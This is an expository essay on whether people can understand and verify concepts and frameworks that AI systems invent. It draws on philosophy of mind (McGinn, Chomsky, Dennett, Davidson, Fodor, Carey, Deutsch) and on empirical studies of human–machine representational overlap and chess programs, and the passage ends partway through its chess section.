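# Checking ideas that machines can invent and people cannot

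## What does it mean for a machine to have a framework that people could not produce?

A student in a first calculus course learns to find the slope of a curve and the area under it, and by the end of the year can apply both to problems not in the textbook. Almost no such student would have invented calculus. *What makes an idea understandable*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, describes such subjects as chains of prerequisites, in which understanding a differential equation requires knowing what a derivative is, which in turn requires knowing what a continuous function is. A teacher takes the student through these prerequisites in order, whereas Newton and Leibniz had no one to guide them when they worked out calculus in the seventeenth century.

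Everyone relies on ideas they did not come up with themselves, and until recently those ideas always came from other people. AI systems now also produce proofs, game strategies and scientific theories that no person had come up with. People can often follow such an idea once they have a description of it. It is less clear whether they can tell a sound one from a faulty one, because reviewers normally rely on their experience of similar work, and no reviewer has that experience here.

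### Concepts, frameworks and gaps

The entry on concepts in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines them as "recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts". Someone who thinks that birds fly combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying, and can reuse either in another thought. This definition works well for people, but applying it to machines would first require deciding whether they have conscious thoughts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) needed a definition that avoids this question, because they were looking for new chess concepts inside a computer program. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", where "knowledge" is information that helps with some task and "unit" means that the concept carries nothing irrelevant. Someone who has the concept of a beak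 can pick out the beaks on birds, and a program that can do this has the concept too, in this modest sense.

A framework is a connected set of concepts, definitions and principles for asking and answering questions in some area. Calculus is an example. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) uses a simpler example, the natural numbers, to show how people build a framework. They introduce numerals such as "five", the general word "number", words for properties and relations such as "prime" and "greater than", and rules for reasoning with all of these. Nobody can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred until these are in place. So a new framework brings new answers and also questions that nobody could have asked before.

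A representational gap is a difference between the concepts a machine uses and those people use for the same subject. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) traces such differences to what a system has experienced, what tasks and goals it trained on, and how it is built. People and machines differ in all of these, so we should expect some gap even when both do the same job equally well. A machine that reinvented calculus might arrive at the textbook version or at one that no mathematician would recognize.

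### Producing, grasping and checking

Producing an idea means inventing it, grasping it means understanding it once someone has described it, and checking it means finding out whether it is right. A good mathematician can usually do all three, but each can happen without the other two. A program that prints strings of symbols at random will sooner or later print a true formula without understanding or testing it. A reader of the history of physics can understand the luminiferous ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, without having invented it or found out that it does not exist. And anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051 without knowing how to find the factors of a number or why somebody wanted these.

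Grasping is the hardest of these to observe from outside. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance as ½ × g × t², where g is the pull of gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and gets only 76%. Chen and colleagues report the view of the philosopher James Woodward, who ties grasping to the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. If the object falls on the Moon, EQUATION needs only a new value for g, but LOOK-UP has no entry. Chen and colleagues do not declare a winner, since the verdict depends on what one takes understanding to be. Still, LOOK-UP is like a student who has memorized last year's exam answers, and most teachers would want to know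 if a student had done that.

A person can understand a framework without having produced it, which makes a practical test possible. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives a classification by the computer scientist Donald Michie. A weak machine learner gets better at prediction as it sees more data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong one teaches it to people, and the evidence that this worked is that they can then use it correctly, ideally on problems they could not solve before.

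This report often refers to two kinds of software, one that produces ideas and one that checks them. The first kind, a large language model such as Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network, which is a program whose behavior comes from a vast number of adjustable numerical settings rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its developers tune those settings by having it predict the next piece of text in enormous amounts of mostly human writing. They then train it further on human instructions, preferences and evaluations, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes. It can write essays, computer code and mathematical arguments, and its wrong arguments can read as smoothly as its right ones.

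A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software in which people or machines write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step, so the rest of the system, including any program that searches for the proof, does not have to be trusted. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text from Peano Lab, summarizes this as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes", where a tactic is a small program that builds pieces of a proof.

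The kernel checks a proof without understanding it. That is not a defect in a checker, but it means a proof can pass while its readers still don't understand it. This has happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge made the proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean.

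### The human space and the machine space

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a simple picture of the representational gap, which she presented in a 2022 talk that AIhub summarized in *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). She draws two overlapping circles. One, H, holds the concepts people have, along with the knowledge and abilities that come with them. The other, M, holds the same for machines. This leaves three regions:

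- H ∩ M, the overlap, for what both have;
- H − M, for what only people have;
- M − H, for what only machines have.

An item in the last region is a machine-only concept: a machine uses it and no person yet has it.

Machine and human concepts overlap more than one might guess. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Schut and colleagues studied, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its network after training.

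*Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) introduces the idea of something outside one's circle with an example about two people and the Korean word *jeong*. The word names an attachment that is less than love and more than liking, is never romantic, and takes time to grow. A listener from another culture can come to understand it, but has to learn a good deal about Korean culture to do so. Kim's example of something in M − H is the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Kim thinks players can perhaps follow the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but do not know how to generalize it.

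Any beginner could have played AlphaGo's move. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people lacked the general pattern on the board that led AlphaGo to play it. That is a reasonable guess about what went on inside the program, but the move alone does not establish that such a pattern exists. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge people do not have. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. A machine can therefore beat every human player without having any concept that people lack.

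The circles also simplify what they represent. Hewitt and colleagues expect that closer inspection would show many concepts in the overlap to be two different concepts. Their example is a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers named it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment, but they had found only a machine concept that partly agrees with it. The letters' meanings also vary between papers. Pierucci and colleagues place H entirely inside M, because their H contains only the model's representations that people can interpret.

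A concept leaves M − H on the day a person learns it, and Kim's stated aim is to make the overlap grow. So a machine-only concept is one that nobody has now, which doesn't mean that nobody could have produced it. To tell whether anyone could have, we need to know what kept people from producing it.

### Why an idea may be out of reach

Sometimes people haven't produced an idea because nobody has looked for it. Researchers work with the methods and colleagues they have, and a sensible idea may need a combination that no group has. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) searched for such ideas systematically in *The Alien Space of Science*. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks, then scored combinations of blocks on whether they fit together as a piece of research and on whether any existing community of authors was placed to propose them. They wanted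 ideas that were high on the first score and low on the second. To test the method, they built everything from data older than 2025 and looked for combinations that first appeared in 2025 papers. When they gave weight to the second score, they found strictly novel combinations at up to 3.24 times the rate of chance. The effect is modest, and people wrote those 2025 papers without the method, so the ideas that had looked unavailable to the field were never beyond human ability. Artiles and colleagues say that such ideas may look obvious in hindsight.

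In other cases people know what they are looking for, but the search is too long. Everyone who has learned to multiply knows what a factor is, but nobody can find the factors of a 200-digit number by hand. Early chess engines were a milder case. They worked from human knowledge of the game but did more calculation than any player could.

Habit is a subtler obstacle, because it can make people overlook an idea that is easy to state. Schut and colleagues give a chess position in which White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would press the attack, but AlphaZero pulls the queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, yet it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn which concepts belong to which kinds of position and stop considering the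 others, whereas AlphaZero formed its own associations from scratch.

The remaining possibility is that the human mind cannot form the idea. Pierucci and colleagues separate this from the cases above, and use the name xeno-representation for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers might be able to locate it inside the network, measure when it is active, and change the model's behavior by altering it, yet still be unable to say what it distinguishes. An electronic nose suggests what this could be like. It registers a chemical as the joint response, over time, of an array of gas sensors. A network that learns from those signals may come to rely on differences that match no human sensation and have no short description in any language. Pierucci and colleagues treat whether language models contain xeno-representations as a question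 for experiment.

If people missed an idea because the search was too long or habit led them elsewhere, they already have the concepts it requires or can build them. A description is then enough for them to understand it, given time and perhaps a good teacher. If the human mind cannot form the idea, a description may not help. It will often be hard to know which is the case. *What makes an idea understandable* separates ideas that are unnatural to a culture from ideas that are unnatural to human brains, but concedes that an idea no person could interpret would be hard to tell apart from one that people had framed badly or studied with poor tools. A medieval scholar who encountered calculus without a teacher might well have concluded that it was beyond the human mind.

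### What a checker may be asking

People checking a framework that a machine has produced may want to know whether it is true, whether it means what they think it means, or whether it is a good way to see the subject. They can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Truth requires different things in different areas. A theorem needs a valid proof, a chess plan has to work against the best replies, and a physical theory has to predict what instruments record.

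Even in mathematics, a valid proof does not guarantee that a statement means what people think it means. The reference manual for Lean distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone mistakenly enters a definition of "prime" into Lean that includes every odd number. The proof is now trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept it, but nobody would have learned anything about primes, because the formal statement was not faithful to the informal claim as people understood it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof, therefore lists the correctness of the statement and the validity of the proof as separate items.

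Whether a framework is a good way to see its subject is another kind of question. Carnap distinguished questions asked inside a framework, which logic or observation can answer, from the question of whether to adopt the framework at all. He held that adopting a framework is a practical decision that depends on how efficient, fruitful and simple it is to use, which are matters of degree. Philosophers who believe that numbers exist independently of any language think Carnap left out the question of whether the things a framework refers to are real. He replied that nobody had yet given that question a clear meaning.

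His best example is the choice of numbers for measuring space. Physicists could describe every position with fractions alone, and no observation would contradict them, since every measurement comes out as a fraction. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is not a fraction, so they would have to give up ordinary geometry and use much more complicated mathematics. They use the real numbers because the mathematics is simpler.

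## Can people understand an idea they could never have thought of?

Physicists understood the real numbers, so they could choose them for their usefulness, but people may not understand a framework that a machine invents. Long before machines produced any theories, philosophers argued about whether some true theories are beyond human understanding, mostly in relation to consciousness and free will. They seldom distinguished producing an idea from understanding it, so their arguments should be applied with some care to ideas that people didn't produce.

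### Cognitive closure, problems and mysteries

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that there is a true theory of how the brain produces consciousness, but that people will never find it. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp. Closure depends on the kind of mind. Armadillos cannot grasp elementary arithmetic but people can, and the armadillos' limit is no reason to think that arithmetic is mysterious in itself.

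McGinn imagines what closure would be like for a "Humean mind", named after David Hume, which can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and could wonder why. It could never find the answer, because the answer is about molecules and it has never perceived one. McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness, and argues for this in steps:

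1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how the brain gives rise to consciousness.
2. People could discover P only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience reveals the experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Observing the brain reveals only things laid out in space, and no spatial property would make the link to consciousness intelligible.
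5. Inferring something unobserved does not help, because explaining physical observations never requires anything except more physical properties.
6. So people cannot form the concept of P.

The fifth step looks weakest. McGinn supports it with the concept of a molecule, which people formed by imagining much smaller versions of things they can see. But physicists got the curvature of four-dimensional space-time from mathematics, and McGinn himself grants that mathematical concepts do not seem tied to perception or introspection. He uses this point to imagine a godlike mind that would find the problem easy. People have mathematical concepts too, though, so it is not clear why they should be limited to the methods in steps 3 to 5. Demircioğlu argues separately, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, that McGinn's reasons for thinking people cannot solve the problem are incompatible with his claim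 that it has a natural solution.

Closure in this sense depends on how a mind forms concepts, not on how much brainpower it has. McGinn expects that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still fail if they formed their concepts as we do. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, suggests that "we're smart in the wrong way".

McGinn briefly considers God simply giving people P. He thinks the mystery would then disappear, but he treats the supposition as impossible because people could not form the concept they would need to understand what they were given. They would have a word with no concept behind it. *Mysterianism Revisited* (McGinn, 2014) lists the thesis that "We can speak of what we cannot know". The letter P is an example, since readers can follow an entire article about P without finding out what it is.

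The linguist Noam Chomsky reaches a similar conclusion from biology. He calls questions within human cognitive capacities "problems" and those beyond them "mysteries". In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) argues that there are mysteries for people because people are organisms, and he regards this argument as a truism. The genetic endowment that lets an organism develop in one way prevents it from developing in others, so whatever enables us to grow arms and legs also stops us from growing wings. The mind is part of the organism, so the same should hold for thought. Rats cannot learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train, and Chomsky sees no reason why people wouldn't have similar blind spots.

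It is hard to deny that there are limits of some kind, but the argument does not show where they are or whether they apply to producing ideas or to grasping them. In *What kind of creatures are we*, Chomsky borrows from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce the notion that the mind supplies a limited stock of "admissible hypotheses" from which inquiry starts. Ideas outside the stock are either wholly inaccessible or too remote for anyone to reach in practice. An idea that is merely too remote might be easy to understand once someone presents it, as the answer to a riddle often is. The rats face a more severe limit, because training is the closest thing a rat has to an explanation, and it does not help them.

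### If we understand the question, can we understand the answer?

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a book by McGinn, Dennett (1991) accepts that some things might forever defy human understanding but denies that McGinn has found one. McGinn had compared people facing consciousness with monkeys, who cannot grasp what an electron is. Dennett points out that a monkey cannot understand the questions about electrons either, and "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the questions about consciousness. Dennett challenges McGinn to name a creature that definitely understands some question but is definitely incapable of understanding the answer.

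Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor have often praised the human ability to parse, and so presumably understand, an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett also uses this point against them, asking why people who can understand all of these sentences couldn't understand the ones that state the solution.

Whether this works depends on the kind of question. Anyone who understands a yes-or-no question understands its answer, because the answer just affirms or denies the statement in the question. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A bright twelve-year-old can understand the question of whether it is true, and therefore the answer, which is yes. But Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, which shows why it is true, relies on elliptic curves and modular forms, which do not appear in the question.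 Most people who understand the theorem will never follow the proof. They are not quite the creature Dennett asked for, since some of them could follow it after years of study, but they show that understanding a "why" question does not supply the concepts in its answer.

The point about sentences has a similar weakness. A reader who has never studied topology can parse the simple English sentence "Every compact Hausdorff space is normal" without having any idea what it means. Chomsky observes, in reply to another critic, that English has infinitely many sentences but does not include Greek, and some answers may need words that no language has yet.

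I don't think Dennett's reply works as a proof, but it is still a good challenge. McGinn's human examples are that a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and that people cannot conceive of a bat's experience of echolocation. Dennett objects that McGinn assumes both claims without arguing for them.

History also partly supports Dennett's view. Dennett (1994) argues in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* that comparing a human brain with an animal brain is almost beside the point, because language gives each person the benefit of everyone else's thinking. People today easily understand ideas that were unthinkable for the geniuses of their grandparents' generation, which is good evidence that people can understand ideas they could not have produced. But those ideas all came from other humans, and the dispute is about ideas that no human could have produced.

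### Theories that people can use but not picture

"Understanding" here can mean producing a true theory of something or grasping that theory intuitively. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) call the inability to do the first "representational closure" and the inability to do the second "psychological closure". People might have only the second problem, in which case they would have a correct theory that never made sense to them.

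In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) use the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Hardly anyone can picture one, but counting its corners and edges is easy. Sliding a square at right angles to itself makes a cube. The cube contains two copies of the square, plus a new edge traced out by each corner, so it has 2 × 4 = 8 corners and 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 edges. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction works the same way and gives 2 × 8 = 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Anyone can check this arithmetic without picturing the fourth direction.

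Quantum mechanics is the more important case, because it describes the actual world. Vlerick and Boudry point to superposition, in which a particle seems to be in two places at once. Suppose a half-silvered mirror gives a single photon, a particle of light, two possible paths, and a second such mirror brings the paths together in front of two detectors. For each detector, the theory assigns each path a number called an amplitude. To get the probability that the photon arrives at a detector, a physicist adds that detector's amplitudes and squares the result. Engineers can adjust the paths so that the amplitudes for one detector are ½ and −½, which add up to 0, so the photon never arrives there. If they then block one of the paths, only a single ½ remains, and the photon now arrives with probability (½)² = ¼. Students learn this calculation, and experiments agree with it, but it is very hard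 to picture a single particle behaving this way.

Vlerick and Boudry conclude that an intuitive sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a true theory. Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy made sense to people for centuries but was false. They accuse McGinn of confusing the two kinds of closure, because he describes how our heads spin when we think about consciousness and concludes that we cannot have the true theory of it. This criticism seems fair for the passages they quote from his 1993 book, but less fair for his 1989 article, where he argues that people cannot form the relevant concept at all.

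Boudry and colleagues charge Chomsky with overlooking the possibility that science could progress beyond human comprehension, but his 2014 lecture describes something very like it. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another at a distance with nothing in between, yet his law of gravitation required it. His successors used the law anyway. Chomsky says scientists gave up on finding a world that people could conceive and settled for theories that people could understand.

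Even the limits of intuition may change. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observed that three ideas were once as counterintuitive as quantum mechanics: that the Earth moves, that microscopic organisms cause disease, and that solid objects are mostly empty inside.

Arguments about the limits of "the human mind" also tend to leave out the tools people think with. Dennett remarks that our brains probably could not grasp long division without pencil and paper. Boudry and colleagues develop this into a general reply to McGinn and Chomsky. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that convert it into something visible. No scientist can model the climate in their head, but scientists can model it with mathematics and computers. No single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues think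 the scientific community does. They expect any limit to be gradual, with each advance taking more effort than the last, rather than a point where science suddenly stops.

They also want anyone who believes in a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination of such aids would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could show this, because the combinations are endless, so the demand does not settle much. The aids also extend some abilities more than others. A climate scientist can get a good forecast from a computer model without learning why it came out that way, and a physicist who understands one part of the Higgs discovery has to take most of the rest on trust.

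### Could a framework be wholly untranslatable?

Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, distinguishes being unable to understand a part of the world from being unable to understand a way of representing it. Alien scientists might study the same world we do but describe it in terms we could never understand. Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) is the classic argument that this possibility makes no sense when taken to the extreme.

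Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or as a group of languages that people can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language we could not translate at all. To recognize it as a language, we would have to think that its speakers were expressing beliefs and intentions, and we could hardly credit them with detailed beliefs without interpreting some of what they said.

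Davidson argues that we have no understanding of what it is for a language's sentences to be true apart from translating them into a language we know. He uses this to reject the suggestion that an alien language could be largely true even if we could never translate it. His argument relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth. For each sentence of the language, the theory has to deliver a result such as: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

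The philosopher Thomas Nagel disagreed with Davidson. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They could never understand general relativity, but if one of them used Davidson's reasoning to argue that there was nothing there to understand, that person would be wrong. Perhaps other beings can likewise understand things that we never could. I find this convincing against the strongest version of Davidson's conclusion. But his argument still supports a weaker claim about evidence, that if we could interpret nothing a being said, we would have little reason to think it was saying anything.

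Davidson argues separately that the notion of a different conceptual scheme is no clearer when translation fails only partially. Suppose a ketch, a two-masted sailboat, goes by, and a friend with good eyesight admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast further back. Either the friend has misjudged the position of the mast or uses the word differently. We decide by assuming that most of what the friend believes is true, which philosophers call the principle of charity, and then choosing the reading that fits best. Davidson holds that no general rule separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

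Davidson's argument allows for ordinary, partial gaps between sets of concepts. English speakers can learn what *jeong* means because they already share enough with Korean speakers, and the argument requires this kind of shared background. But it also makes gaps hard to diagnose. In the case of the "sentiment neuron", researchers could say that the network has our concept of sentiment and misjudges some texts, or that it has a slightly different concept and applies it correctly. Davidson would expect the evidence to leave some such cases unsettled.

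### Learning a concept richer than those one has

Even where there is enough common ground to start a lesson, Fodor thought it was puzzling how anybody learns a new concept. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it against examples. Suppose a teacher uses the made-up word "blick" for anything that is red or round. A child looks at examples and eventually guesses correctly. To make that guess, the child must already be able to think "red or round", so the child has learned which concept the word stands for but has not acquired a new one.

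The result is harmless for combinations like this, since nobody objects to building new concepts from old ones. The problem is concepts that the learner cannot build this way. A mind that has "and", "or" and "not" but nothing equivalent to "all" can say that this swan is white and that swan is white. But it cannot state a hypothesis about what "all" means for a collection with no fixed size, because stating it would require "all". Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a richer system of concepts by testing hypotheses in a poorer one. He also thought that most everyday concepts are not combinations of simpler ones, and so must be innate. Dennett mocks this conclusion because it implies that Aristotle had the concept of an airplane and "just never got around to using" it.

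*The Origin of Concepts* (2009), by the psychologist Susan Carey, argues that people can acquire concepts they previously had no way to represent. Her main case is how children learn numbers. Infants can keep track of three or four individual objects at once and compare larger collections approximately, but neither ability can represent exactly seven. Toddlers then learn to recite "one, two, three, four" much as they learn a nursery rhyme. A two-year-old may be able to recite to ten and still hand over a random handful when an experimenter asks for two toys. Over the following year or more, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Often between the ages of three and four, the child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and from then on understands "seven" to mean exactly seven.

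On this account, the child begins with a list of symbols that have hardly any meaning except their order, and later learns what they mean by matching the list to small collections that the child already understands. The child never has to state the new concept in terms of the old ones, a step Fodor thought unavoidable. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

The psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that what the child notices does not rule out other number systems. A child who knows the words up to ten could just as well conclude that the numbers start again after ten, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. Children do end up with the ordinary numbers, so something must rule out the alternatives, and Carey's critics suspect that children have it from the start. Her account may therefore be incomplete, but it fits the way people learn difficult subjects. Many calculus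 students can differentiate x² long before they can explain what a derivative is.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the most optimistic view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument relies on the fact that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks that the brain is universal in this sense and that explaining is a form of computation. If so, an alien or a machine might think faster or remember more than we do, but it could not understand anything that we could not in principle understand. People could make up for the difference in speed and memory with better tools.

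Chomsky replies that infinite is not the same as limitless. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but √2 is not one of them. This reply is effective against anyone who infers that people can explain everything because they can go on explaining forever. It does not answer the argument from computers, because a universal computer's range is not only infinite but also includes whatever any other computer can do.

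That argument also has a gap, because carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. Searle's critics have replied that the man and the book together might understand Chinese, but even then the man himself would not.

Memory and time are also more serious limits than the phrase "in principle" suggests. A person who did one step every second for eighty years, without sleeping, would do about 2.5 billion steps. A single core of an ordinary laptop processor does about that many in one second. People understand complicated things by finding shorter explanations, but Deutsch's argument does not guarantee that a short explanation exists in every case.

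### When the framework comes from somewhere else

Suppose a machine supplies a framework with a full description, and after a year good reviewers still cannot make sense of it. McGinn would allow that their minds may be unable to grasp it, in which case better explanations will not help. Chomsky's example of the rats raises the same possibility, although the ideas he calls "too remote" might still be understood. Dennett and Deutsch would tell the reviewers to keep trying, with better notation and more colleagues. Carey's account suggests that they could learn the symbols and rules by rote, apply them to easy cases and see whether the meaning follows. A year of failure would not refute any of these views, because none of them specifies how long understanding should take.

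Given Vlerick and Boudry's distinction, the reviewers can in the meantime calculate with the framework and compare the results with what they observe, as physicists do with superposition. This helps only if the framework has observable consequences. They should also be careful about getting used to the framework, because a difficulty can stop bothering people without being resolved. Chomsky quotes the nineteenth-century historian Friedrich Lange, who noted that people had grown so accustomed to forces acting across empty space that they no longer found any difficulty in them.

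The reviewers may come to feel that they understand the framework. If Fodor is right, they will have assembled it from concepts they already had, so people could have thought of it even though no one did. Feeling that they understand it is no evidence that it is true, since astronomers understood Ptolemy's system and it was wrong. By Davidson's principle of charity, the reviewers will also have made sense of the framework partly by assuming that most of it is right, which is what they were supposed to check. Where it contradicts something they believe, it may be wrong about a familiar concept or right about an unfamiliar one.

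## Do machines hold concepts that people lack, and can experts learn them?

Philosophical arguments cannot settle whether machines already have concepts that people lack. Researchers have looked for evidence by comparing how people and machines sort the same objects and answer the same test questions. One group also extracted concepts from a chess program and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

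### Are representations becoming more alike?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can't compare these numbers directly with what happens in a person's mind, so they compare which items the network and people treat as similar. Suppose a network gives similar numbers to a dog and a wolf and very different ones to a truck. If people also pick the truck as the odd one out, they agree with the network on this set. Researchers can repeat the test with thousands of objects to see how far the agreement extends.

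*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, is the best-known case for convergence. It argues that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues compared networks trained only on pictures with language models trained only on text, using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the picture network represented most similarly, made the same kind of list from the language model's representations of the captions, and counted the items on both lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists matched those of the picture network. Huh and colleagues think this happens because pictures and text both record the same world. They also argue that there are far fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one task well, so capable networks should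 end up with similar representations.

The highest overlap in neighbors that Huh and colleagues found was about 16%. Chance would give about 1%, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbors still differed. They left open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that making a network larger can raise its similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall structure of two representations, but the networks still tended to agree on which items are neighbors.

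Machines that agree completely with one another may still disagree with people. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks' odd-one-out choices with human ones. A network's size and design made little difference to how well it matched people, but its training data and training task mattered a good deal.

More recent comparisons of machine and human concepts have had mixed results. Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models about 1,854 objects, and could account for them with 66 dimensions that people can interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a food. Mahner and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis of an image network and found that it relied much more than people do on what objects look like, and less on what they are. Some of its dimensions seemed easy to name,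 but comparing them directly with the human ones revealed substantial differences.

All of these studies use things that people already know, like dogs and trucks. They can show whether a network shares our concepts, but they are poorly suited to finding distinctions that we don't make.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap may narrow while machines are approaching human ability, but will probably widen once machines can do things that people don't know how to do. They are responding to the expectation that larger models will close the gap by themselves, since models that once struggled to write a coherent paragraph now write good poetry and code. Their prediction needn't hold in every case, because a machine can surpass people through computing power alone. Good performance also doesn't guarantee good concepts. Researchers found that one model predicted planetary orbits well without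 having learned Newton's law of gravitation.

### Similar scores, different answers

Two groups can get the same score on a test by getting different questions right. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared 931 high school students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test, which each chatbot took twenty times. The students got 71% of the answers right on average and the chatbots 76%. But 66% of the students answered the last question correctly, compared with 24% of the chatbots' attempts. On the 20th question, every chatbot attempt was correct, compared with 55% of the students.

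Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students and chatbots that had done equally well on the rest of the test, to separate such differences from general ability. Test designers use this method to find questions that are unfair to a particular group, such as a mathematics problem that is hard mainly because of its wording. The researchers also repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots to check for false alarms.

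The chatbots found different questions hard, but they may have misread parts of the test. It included figures and formulas, and they had to read it from a PDF file. The difference is therefore not enough to show that they have different concepts of chemistry.

Factor analysis looks for groups of questions on which answers rise and fall together. For instance, people who do well at algebra tend to do well at geometry, which suggests a common ability behind both. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) applied this method to a questionnaire that measures four styles of humor. Different samples of people gave very consistent patterns, but none of the six language models reproduced the four styles. The models may represent humor differently from people, or the questionnaire may not work on them, because it was designed for people who can report how they joke with their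 friends.

By contrast, *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) found factors that were easy to name. It analyzed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions from well-known tests and identified three factors: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense about procedures, and resistance to common misconceptions. Two features of the study weaken it as evidence for shared concepts. The researchers used three factors because the result was then stable and interpretable, and selecting for interpretability favors factors that people can understand. For each factor, the questions that counted most came largely from a single test, which people had written to measure something they had already named.

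Answers alone therefore don't tell us much about the concepts behind them. For that, researchers have to look inside the machine.

### Looking inside chess programs

Chess is a good place to look because people have written down what they know about it for centuries, and programs have played it better than any person since the late 1990s. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human concepts in the program's network. It also used a method that groups activations without using predefined concepts, and some of these groups made sense to people. Many of the human concepts became detectable around the point in training when the program's opening play was developing fastest.

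The overlap may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most for its play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of network that plays at grandmaster level. They tried to detect human concepts, such as control of the center, from the activations at each layer. Accuracy reached up to 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of a move. They describe this as a drift toward "alien representations". That may be right, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the deeper layers hold new concepts. A network that has already used a fact about the center to narrow down its moves may no longer need to represent it.

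### How to find a concept without knowing what it is

Schut and colleagues wanted to find new concepts in AlphaZero. They could not search for these by name, so they used the program's choices to find them.

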